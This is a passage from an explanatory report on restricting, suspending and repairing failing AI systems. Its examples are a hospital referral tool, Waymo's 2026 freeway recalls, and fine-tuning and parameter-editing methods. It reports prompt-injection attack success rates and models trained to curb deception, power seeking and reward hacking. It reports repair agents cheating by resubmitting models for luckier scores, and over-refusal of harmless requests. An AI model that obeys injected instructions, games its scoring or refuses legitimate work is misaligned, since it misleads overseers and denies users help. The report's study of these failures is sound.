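Over five years, review alone matches retraining alone if clinicians catch about 68% of errors. Before treating review as a substitute for a fix, the hospital should therefore measure what share of errors its clinicians catch, for instance by adding letters with known errors to those they review.

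The estimate of $5,000 per miss is less certain than the other figures. Most misses may do little harm while a few lead to a death, and people reasonably disagree about what dollar value to put on either. With a catch rate of 80%, review is still worthwhile if a miss costs more than $781. Adding retraining to review would pay for itself within five years if each miss cost at least $15,000, even with the regression.

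The legal readings of Article 9 can also be applied to these numbers. Under a plain cost-benefit comparison, a provider whose customer already had good reviewers could decline to retrain, because it would spend $300,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm over five years. Under Teichmann's reading, someone would have to decide whether a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. A literal reading seems to require retraining whatever it costs. But a provider could reply that this version of the fix hardly changes the overall risk and harms patients with typed letters, so the literal reading might require it to find a better fix.

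### Who pays and who is harmed

The calculation adds up costs that fall on different parties. The provider would normally pay for retraining, although it might pass on some of the cost in its prices. The hospital pays the clinicians. Patients suffer most of the harm from missed cases, and the hospital bears part of it when a late diagnosis makes treatment more expensive.

For the provider, retraining costs $300,000, review costs nothing and a warning costs almost nothing. If the provider ends up paying compensation for a tenth of the harm, retraining saves it only $56,000 a year and takes more than five years to recover its cost, compared with six and a half months when all the harm is counted. A provider that considered only its own finances would probably issue the warning and leave the hospital to arrange reviews. The law limits this somewhat, because a warning does not generally excuse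 an unsafe design.

The case for retraining also depends on how many customers use the tool. The 15-year repayment period assumes that only one hospital benefits. If 20 similar hospitals used the tool, all with good reviewers, retraining would prevent 80 misses a year, worth $400,000, and repay its cost in nine months. Retraining would not be worth $300,000 to any single hospital, but the provider could pay for it once and improve the tool for all of them. A provider that cites one customer's figures to justify not retraining leaves out most of the benefit.

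There is a serious argument for counting costs even where patients' health is at stake. A hospital's budget pays for care, so money it spends on one precaution is unavailable for another. A hospital that had to pay the $300,000 itself could instead spend it on having clinicians read 12,000 typed letters. At the 80% rate, they would catch about 19 misses, roughly as many as adding retraining to review would prevent in five years. The argument is much weaker if the provider would pay, because the money it saves does not go to patients.

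The choice also affects groups of patients differently. Under review, the tool and the clinicians together miss an urgent case in about 1.1% of handwritten letters and 0.2% of typed ones. With retraining as well, the rates are 0.28% and 0.24%. Adding retraining hardly changes the total, but it nearly closes the gap between the two groups. If handwritten letters came mainly from small practices in poorer areas, the hospital might decide that closing the gap justifies adding retraining. Patients with typed letters could object that 38 more of their urgent cases would be missed each year as a result. The European Commission's text does not settle this, but it requires providers to consider adverse effects on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. It also requires every hazard to be acceptable separately, so a provider cannot justify a bad result for one group just by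 pointing to a good total.

A patient could fairly ask whether the provider would have made the same choice if it had to bear all the harm and pay for the reviews. With one customer and clinicians who catch 80% of errors, it might well have, because review alone misses fewer errors than retraining alone and costs less overall. If the clinicians catch only 40%, retraining is clearly better after the first year, and a provider that still leaves the work to the hospital saves its own money by putting patients at greater risk.

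## Restricting or suspending use until there is a remedy

Retraining the referral tool might take months, during which the hospital would miss about four urgent cases in handwritten letters every week. The hospital can prevent most of these misses sooner by not using the tool on those letters. An organisation can restrict or suspend a system before choosing a permanent response, and often before anyone knows what caused the failure.

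### What an organisation can do at once

The hospital could restrict the system's scope by telling its clerks to send handwritten letters straight to a clinician. Like human review, this requires a sign that a person or program can recognise before the system acts. The sign usually appears in far more cases than the failure does, so some routine patients might wait longer for a reply.

Sometimes only one feature is at fault, and the rest of the system can work without it. If the tool also drafted replies to doctors, and the drafts contained invented details, the hospital could switch off the drafting and keep the sorting. Everyone who used the drafting would lose it, including the doctors whose drafts had been fine.

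An organisation can also roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. A rollback works only if the earlier version lacks the fault and still runs. It would not fix Whisper, whose earlier versions also invented text. Users also lose the newer version's other improvements. If the hospital installed the retrained tool and then rolled it back because it missed more in typed letters, the old errors on handwriting would return.

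Operators can withdraw the whole system even if they can't recognise the conditions in which it fails and have no sound earlier version to restore. However, they need another way to get the work done, and users lose everything the system did for them.

How quickly use can be restricted or suspended depends on who controls the system. A company that runs its own service can change it for everyone within hours. OpenAI can't do that for copies of Whisper that people have downloaded, so each deployer has to restrict its own use.

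### Flooded roads

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, restricted its cars repeatedly in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo reported the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes that same day to restrict its cars at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads.

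Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, the formal step that US law requires when a manufacturer finds a safety defect. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns them all and had already applied the restriction to every one, so none had to go to a workshop.

Under the restriction, Waymo could use the weather and location to keep a car from reaching the water. This did not depend on the software making the right decision at the water's edge, where the software had failed. But such a rule presumably also keeps cars off many roads that are merely wet.

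The April limits were also only an interim measure. NHTSA noted in its reply that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes this to extreme weather and to problems with cars driving into flooded areas. Waymo apparently did not trust the April limits enough to keep running through those storms.

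### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo responded more narrowly to another failure that spring. On 11 April one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway, and on 19 April five more did the same. An internal safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that this restriction applied in Phoenix. Waymo's cars continued to use freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area.

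On 18 May, seven Waymos there drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, said his car sped up despite construction signs and lights while police pursued it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he said he had thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40.

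The next day Waymo took its cars off all freeways but kept running them on surface streets. Waymo later reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Neither possible cause was specific to Phoenix. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the same generation of driving system, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

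The reasons also help explain why Waymo banned its cars from freeways altogether, even though most stretches had no construction. A rule to avoid construction zones would have been useless whenever the software failed to recognise one. Waymo could add planned closures to its maps, but road crews also close lanes at short notice. A car can always detect whether it is on a freeway, so Waymo could enforce a freeway ban.

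Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, a little over five weeks after the halt.

The failure recurred in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure" to closed lanes. The company did not stop freeway driving, and on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

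This time a regulator acted first. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The department cited the entries into construction zones and a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets too, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

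On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. The summer recall had covered only the fifth generation of the driving system, because other cars could not yet drive on freeways without a driver. The new recall also covers the sixth generation. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that freeway driving is again banned while Waymo works on a remedy.

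Waymo's other recall that day, over how its cars responded to police officers directing traffic by hand, needed no such measure because Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed.

### How wide a restriction should be

In April, Waymo restricted its cars only in Phoenix, although cars with the same defect were driving in other cities. Until a company knows the cause of a failure, it has little basis for assuming that the failure will stay where it first appeared. The narrow restriction may have looked reasonable at the time, because all six entries had happened in Phoenix, five of them on one day, which could have pointed to a badly signed closure. The trigger later changed from signs on a ramp to cones between lanes, so a rule about ramps would also have missed the cars in the Bay Area.

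The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose its first complaints all concern one doctor's practice, which sends 400 handwritten letters a year. The hospital could stop using the tool for that practice's handwritten letters only, or for every handwritten letter that clerks recognise. With the costs and catch rate used earlier, the wider restriction costs about $8,500 a month more in clinicians' time. If the fault affects all handwriting, the wider restriction prevents about 11 more misses a month, worth about $55,000. The hospital should therefore choose the wider restriction if the chance that the fault affects all handwriting is more than about 15% (8,500 divided by 55,000).

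How widely to restrict use depends on how the cost of restricting too much compares with the harm from restricting too little. If each miss cost $500 instead of $5,000, the extra reviews would cost more than they saved, even if the hospital were certain that the fault was general. A company can also start with a wide restriction and narrow it as it learns more. If the hospital tested the tool on letters from 20 other practices and found no unusual error rate, it could resume using the tool for those practices within weeks.

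How soon a company restricts use matters as well as how much it restricts. Waymo's committee first met nine days after the first entry in Phoenix, and five more had occurred by then. A car at speed in a construction zone could kill someone, so there is a good case for a brief restriction after a single event while engineers find out whether it will recur. The event might be a stray error, though, and a company that suspended its service after every stray error would hardly operate.

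### When to lift it

Restricting a system makes it harder to gather the evidence that would justify lifting the restriction. While the cars stay off freeways, they produce no new evidence of how they would behave there, so the company has to rely on simulations, test tracks or cars with a human at the wheel. It may then have to reopen the service gradually. The hospital can gather evidence more easily, because it can run a new version of the tool on handwritten letters without acting on the results, and compare those results with the clinicians' decisions.

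In June, Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return, but within California the state now makes that decision. The restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A department spokesperson told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The department therefore has reason to ask for more than a description of new software.

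The order also bars driverless testing on the state's freeways, so Waymo will have to gather much of its evidence elsewhere. This protects road workers from an unproven remedy but could delay an effective one.

### What people lose during a suspension

Suspension takes away a system's benefits along with its failures. The May halt began just before a holiday weekend, and people in San Francisco could no longer take a Waymo to the airport by freeway. Waymo's supporters could make the stronger objection that suspension might increase serious crashes. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports the company's claim that its cars have 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Suppose that this held on freeways and that every passenger switched to a human-driven car. The suspension would then reduce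 serious crashes only if the fault had made Waymo's freeway driving more than 13 times as dangerous.

But Waymo's own claim, which draws on more than 170 million miles of driving, can't support that much. Waymo opened its freeway service only in November 2025, so most of those miles were presumably on other roads. Some passengers would also take a slower Waymo along surface streets instead of switching to a human driver, and others would stay home.

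Waymo can also point out that none of the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. This is reassuring, but 11 entries are a small sample. If the entries were independent, the chance of a collision could still be as high as 24% per entry, by the method used earlier for tests without a failure.

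The people at risk also differ from the people who benefit. A passenger chooses to ride in a Waymo and gets a quicker trip, but a road worker in a closed lane gets nothing from the service and relies on drivers obeying the cones. A lower average crash rate would not make it fair to expose that worker to a hazard the company already knew about, especially when the company could remove the hazard by suspending only its freeway trips.

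A company that believes its system is safer than the alternative has a reason to refuse a request to restrict it. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children were getting on and off school buses, because Waymo's cars had been illegally passing stopped buses. The service could have kept running for the rest of the day. Waymo declined and relied on a software update, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

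The objection is much stronger against withdrawing a whole system. If the hospital stopped using its referral tool, clinicians would have to read all 100,000 letters, at a cost of $2.5 million a year. The tool's misses cause $1.95 million of harm, so this would cost more than it saved even if the clinicians caught every one. The hospital might also have too few clinicians. About 1,920 letters arrive each week, and if clinicians could read only 1,000, about 7,400 would be unread after eight weeks. Unless staff found a way to pick out the urgent ones, a new letter would then wait more than seven weeks before anyone opened it. The delay would also affect patients whose letters the tool would have sorted correctly.

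## Ways to change the system so that it stops failing

While the hospital keeps handwritten letters away from its referral tool, somebody can work on a fix. The fix might be anything from a new sentence in the tool's instructions to a change to particular parameters inside the model. A deployer can often rewrite the instructions or add a filter itself, and can quickly undo either change, but normally only the provider can change the parameters.

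### Instructions, filters and reference sources

Many AI products place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, in front of every request. If the referral tool runs on a language model, the hospital could add a line telling it to mark a letter urgent whenever part of the text is illegible. Writing and testing the line might take a day. The line can cover letters worded in many different ways, because the model can apply a general instruction to cases that nobody listed. But the model may not always follow the instruction, and the line doesn't help when the tool misreads a word that looked clear.

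Instructions in the system prompt can improve a model's behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with using no system prompt. Because the model's parameters stay the same, the old behaviour can return if someone deletes the instructions.

A prompt line written for one model may also work poorly with the next. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* suggests prompt changes for problems developers may observe, such as a model ending its turn before the work is done, and covers instructions written for earlier models. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* that the company asks developers to reconsider lines telling Claude to think carefully. A deployer that has fixed 40 failures by adding a line for each therefore has to retest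 all 40 lines at every upgrade.

A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Suppose the hospital adds one that looks for words such as "bleeding" in handwritten letters and moves letters containing them to the urgent queue. If it finds such words in half of the 200 letters that the tool misses each year, it prevents 100 misses. If it also finds them in 10% of 4,000 routine handwritten letters, it puts 400 routine patients in the urgent queue. A word list misses unusual phrasing and illegible words. A trained classifier handles new phrasing better, but someone still has to choose how readily it flags a letter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline requests because the company chose a wide safety margin.

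Some failures happen because the model lacks information, or lacks a skill that another program has. The hospital could run a handwriting recognition program first, or give the tool the current guidelines on which symptoms need an urgent appointment. When the guidelines change, staff can update the document without retraining the model. This works for new cases as long as the source covers them, but someone has to maintain the source, and its errors become errors in the tool.

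A model may also make claims that its source document does not support. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on tasks that came with a document. Only 57.7% of its responses passed a check for unsupported claims.

### Training on the failure cases

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters. The provider collects letters that the tool misfiled and pairs each with the right answer. A training program computes a loss for each letter, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

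Training on the misfiled letters alone would go wrong, because the right answer to every one of them is "urgent". The model could reduce its loss simply by marking everything urgent. The provider therefore has to add handwritten letters that really are routine, as well as ordinary typed letters, and minimise a combined loss:

*L*(θ) = *L*_fail(θ) + λ *L*_ord(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, *L*_fail is the average loss on the kind of case that fails (handwritten letters), and *L*_ord is the average loss on ordinary cases (typed letters). The provider chooses the weight λ. If λ is zero, training does nothing to limit damage on typed letters. If it is very large, the model hardly changes and the failure remains. For values in between, training settles where any further small change that lowered *L*_fail by λ units would raise *L*_ord by one unit, so λ sets how much repair the provider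 requires for each unit of damage on ordinary cases.

The hospital receives 19 typed letters for every handwritten one, so giving the typed letters' loss a weight of 19 would minimise the total loss over a year's letters if all letters mattered equally. For simplicity, we can assume that the loss tracks the miss rate. With a weight of 1, training would accept a change that prevented 50 misses in handwritten letters and caused almost 950 in typed ones, because each number is about one percentage point of that type of letter. The retraining in the earlier example lowered the miss rate by 3 points on handwritten letters and raised it by 0.04 points on typed ones. Training would accept that change even with a weight of 19, because 19 × 0.04 is 0.76, which is less than 3.

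The trade-off between fixing failures and preserving performance on ordinary cases is worse when both kinds of case depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with *L*_fail = (1 − θ)² and *L*_ord = θ². Before the repair, θ is 0, so ordinary cases have no loss. The combined loss is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a quarter of the failure loss remains and the ordinary loss rises to 0.25. With λ = 4, the ordinary loss rises only to 0.04, but 64% of the failure loss remains. If a second parameter affected only the failure cases, training could remove the failure without harming ordinary cases, whatever the value of λ.

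If a provider has no right answers for ordinary cases, it can penalise the new model for departing from the old model's answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as *L*_ord. For an input *x*, this is the sum over possible answers *y* of *p*₀(*y*|*x*) log(*p*₀(*y*|*x*)/*p*_θ(*y*|*x*)), where *p*₀ is the old model's probability and *p*_θ the new one's. It is zero when the two models agree completely. But this penalty also preserves the old model's mistakes on those cases.

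Mixing ordinary cases into the repair training does not always prevent a regression. In *Where RL Breaks* (2026), language models were repaired by training them further on text related to their failures. Large amounts of this training did harm, and adding text like that used in the original training did not fix the problem. *Where RL Breaks* does not settle why. For a model that has already lost abilities, *HyperRepair* (2026) proposes adding a small network that reads the model's internal states and corrects its output. The provider then has to maintain this network too.

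How widely a repair works depends on how varied the failure cases are. Chen and colleagues ran one repair against a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it processes. The best repair closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. More examples do not necessarily help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times.

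### Changing what training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A provider can therefore try to remove a failure by changing the score. For example, if training penalises every sorting error equally, the tool scores best by marking a letter urgent when the chance that it is urgent exceeds 50%. Penalising a missed urgent letter ten times as heavily as a false alarm lowers the best threshold to one in eleven, or about 9%.

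This change could affect letters of every kind, including ones that nobody collected as failures. But it mostly replaces missed cases with false alarms, which makes the urgent queue longer, and it doesn't improve the tool's reading. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to produce and score many answers. If the score leaves out something that matters, training may make the tool worse in that respect.

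Preference training is a related method that needs fewer resources and uses pairs of answers to the same question. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, usually with the original model as a reference. This relative measure can be misleading because the probability of both answers may fall. One researcher on Chen and colleagues' study avoided the method for this reason, citing a case in which it cut a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% when the developers wanted to raise it.

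Rewarding safe answers often makes a model refuse harmless requests too. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Testing only malicious requests would have missed the increase in refusals of legitimate ones.

### Editing particular parameters

Ordinary fine-tuning can alter behaviour throughout the model. A developer who can find the parameters most responsible for a failure can change only those, much as in the two-parameter example above.

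*RESCUE* (2026) tested a repair method on arithmetic word problems that two models of about 8 billion parameters had got wrong. The method finds a small part of the model linked to the errors, about 1.5% of the eligible rows of parameters, and trains only that part. On a standard maths test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 73% to 77%, while LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, cut its score to 50%. Qwen3-8B improved from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% with LoRA. Many failures remained after the targeted repair, with the Llama model solving 75.5% of the problems collected for repair and the Qwen model 53.5%.

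Another approach calculates the edit directly, without a training run. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) applied this approach to models that write computer code. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the repaired models' success rate rose from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the unrepaired models' rate fell from 17.4% to 13.6%, so the repairs did not depend only on the original wording. On unrelated programming tasks, a measure of text similarity fell by 0.14% and 2.03% in the two larger models and by 4.11% in a smaller one, where the same number of edited neurons made up a larger share of the model. The researchers measured these side effects after repairing one problem at a time. A provider with thousands of failures would have to combine many edits, and the side effects could add up.

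An edit can also help one case and harm another that looks similar. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested an internal edit on reworded questions. The edit corrected two of the 11 that the model had got wrong. Where rewording had made the model more confident in a correct answer, the edit tended to reduce that confidence. The average effect over all 357 reworded questions was close to zero, so it doesn't show either result.

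### A test on ten failures

Chen and colleagues tested such repairs on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure. They used five open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, choosing for each failure a model with plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
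| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States something it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
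| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the scoring instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

To repair each failure, five AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and wrote the code. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents then saw the score, shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

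Three to five tests measured each failure. On each test, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the repair had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. They combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a repair closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 57% but the geometric mean only 40%. They also rejected any repair that clearly damaged general knowledge, maths or the ability to follow instructions.

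By this measure, the best repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, where most of the work took place. For all ten failures, the best repair also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison on conversations that another AI invented to provoke the failure.

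The best method for reducing deception shows how the choice of training examples can prevent a side effect. It trained Gemma on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. Gemma had to correct the false statement and accept the true one. Training on false statements alone might have taught it to contradict everything.

The loss function mattered as well as the training examples. On sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary training on chosen answers closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could construct any examples they wanted. When they could also use KL divergence to train the model towards the answers of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no limits on method, it was 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run on one model, so the differences could partly be luck.

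The repairs for all ten failures reduced the ability to follow instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The researchers' check let these repairs through because, with only 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a larger trial, agents worked on ten safety problems at once in GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02 on a combined scale, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the trial's 73 rejections. The best acceptable repair scored 21.61.

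#### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least one year of experience in technical AI safety and an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored it with the same tests.

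The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, in 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, against 20% for the average idea from six researchers. The best human idea came much closer, and the agents' best method outperformed it by 20%.

The comparison was uneven because the human researchers submitted a plan without seeing any results, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the best method look better than it is. The result supports using agents to search through many possible repairs, since they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. It doesn't establish that agents would beat a researcher who could also run experiments.

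#### Why "well-characterized" matters

All ten failures already had tests, so the agents could find out within hours whether a change had helped. A new or very rare failure may have no test. Chen and colleagues measured only three general abilities and did not check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The hospital's failure will not be well characterized until clinicians have agreed on the right answer for each of a varied set of letters, and until then an agent could raise a score without making patients any safer.

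*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more serious concern that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, if its results are hard for people to judge. Developers would then be confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts even when the tests were clear. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score.

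### Prompt injection: rarer but still possible

AI agents now read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and may wrongly obey instructions in them. An attacker may have put the instructions there, but obeying them is a known failure of the model, one that providers have worked on for years.

Changes to models and their safeguards have made successful prompt injection much rarer. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in May 2026, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded against the model alone and 0.5% with additional safeguards. For its successor, Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, states that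 the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported.

OpenAI's figures show that a similar share of attacks still succeeds. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in direct messages. It resisted 97.13% of attacks in outside content, and the remaining 2.87% of those succeeded. The companies use different tests, so these figures don't show whose model is safer.

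These rates also don't measure how likely an agent is to go wrong on an ordinary web page, since most pages contain no attack. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, by the method used earlier for tests without a failure. The rate could be higher against new kinds of attack.

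Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says a complete fix may not exist, because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text that a user typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. Training can make it less likely to follow instructions that appear in the data, but cannot guarantee that it never will.

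A referral letter shows why the boundary is hard to draw. A doctor may write "please see this patient within two weeks". The tool should treat the request as evidence of urgency, but it shouldn't obey every instruction in a letter. Removing all instructions from the letters would also remove useful medical information.

The NCSC's argument does not rule out a very low failure rate. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the agency sees only "a good chance" that prompt injection attacks will never be eliminated. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* reports that OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025. The company compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but expected to keep reducing the risk by finding new attacks and training against them quickly.

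The NCSC therefore advises developers to limit the damage a misled model can do, as TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports. The hospital's tool needs to read letters and assign them to a queue, but it doesn't need to send emails or open other patients' records. Without those permissions, a tool that followed a hidden instruction could still misfile the letter but could not leak anyone's medical history.

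## Testing whether the change worked

After retraining the referral tool, the provider needs to check whether the tool misses fewer urgent cases in handwritten letters and whether it has become worse at anything else. Engineers call the second check regression testing. After changing an ordinary program, they rerun old tests, and a single failure usually means something has broken. A learned model gets some cases wrong both before and after a change, so the provider has to compare error rates, which vary by chance from one sample of letters to the next.

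### A procedure for the referral tool

Before the repair starts, the provider should set aside some of the letters that the tool got wrong and keep them out of training. A model can memorise its training letters, so testing it on those could make it look repaired when it wasn't. The provider should also divide the letters by doctor, so that no doctor's handwriting appears in both training and testing. Developers who repeatedly test and adjust the repair gradually fit it to the test letters, so they should leave a final set unused until they have finished adjusting.

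Testing only on old failures makes the change look better than it is. The provider picked those letters because the tool got them wrong, so almost any change to the model will correct a few of them by luck. To estimate the new miss rate, the provider also needs to test the tool on a random sample of handwritten letters.

New variants test whether the repair works beyond the letters already collected. Staff could have other people copy the same letters by hand, or could scan them badly. They could also delete only the urgent symptom from a letter, which makes "routine" the right answer. A model that had learned to mark all handwriting urgent would get this letter wrong.

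The provider then reruns the tests on typed letters. If the results are good enough, the hospital can release the new version in stages, for example by starting with one in ten handwritten letters for a month. This limits the damage if something goes badly wrong, but only about 42 letters would go through the new version. Even at the old rate of 4%, it would miss fewer than two urgent cases, so this stage can reveal a serious fault but not a modest change in the miss rate.

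After the full release, clinicians need to keep re-reading randomly chosen letters, because complaints reveal only some of the misses. The hospital should decide beforehand what result would make it restore the old version, such as clinicians finding seven or more misses in the first 250 handwritten letters. With that limit, if the true rate has fallen to 1%, the hospital would reverse a good release only about 1% of the time. If the rate is still 4%, it would detect the failed repair about 87% of the time. A provider that has just spent $300,000 on retraining has a motive to explain away a disappointing figure, which is harder to do if everyone agreed on the limit before seeing the result.

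### Why small regressions escape

In the earlier example, retraining lowers the miss rate on handwritten letters from 4% to 1% and raises it on typed letters from 0.2% to 0.24%. To compare two versions on separate groups of letters, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, which means that the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

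The formula gives a group size of about 420 for handwritten letters and about 215,000 for typed letters. The hospital would need about four and a half years to collect both groups of typed letters. At $25 a letter, it would cost nearly $11 million to have clinicians read them all, in order to detect a regression that causes $190,000 of harm a year.

A provider is therefore far more likely to detect the benefit of its repair than the harm. Suppose it runs a large test of each version, on 10,000 typed letters. It would expect 20 misses from the old version and 24 from the new one. The new version would look no worse than the old in about 30% of such tests, and the difference would be statistically significant in fewer than 10%. The provider could truthfully report that misses in handwritten letters had fallen by three-quarters, with no significant change in typed ones, even though the extra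 misses in typed letters cancel a quarter of the benefit.

A confidence interval for the change would be more informative. With 20 and 24 misses, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.09 percentage points to a rise of 0.17. A rise of 0.17 points would mean about 161 more misses a year in typed letters, more than the 150 that retraining prevents in handwritten ones. So even this test could not rule out that retraining did more harm than good.

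#### Comparing both versions on the same letters

When the two versions sort different letters, one group may contain more difficult letters by chance. The provider can avoid this by running both versions on the same letters. Letters that both get right, or both get wrong, then contribute nothing to the difference. If *b* is the share of letters that only the new version misses, and *c* is the share that only the old version misses, the number of letters needed is approximately

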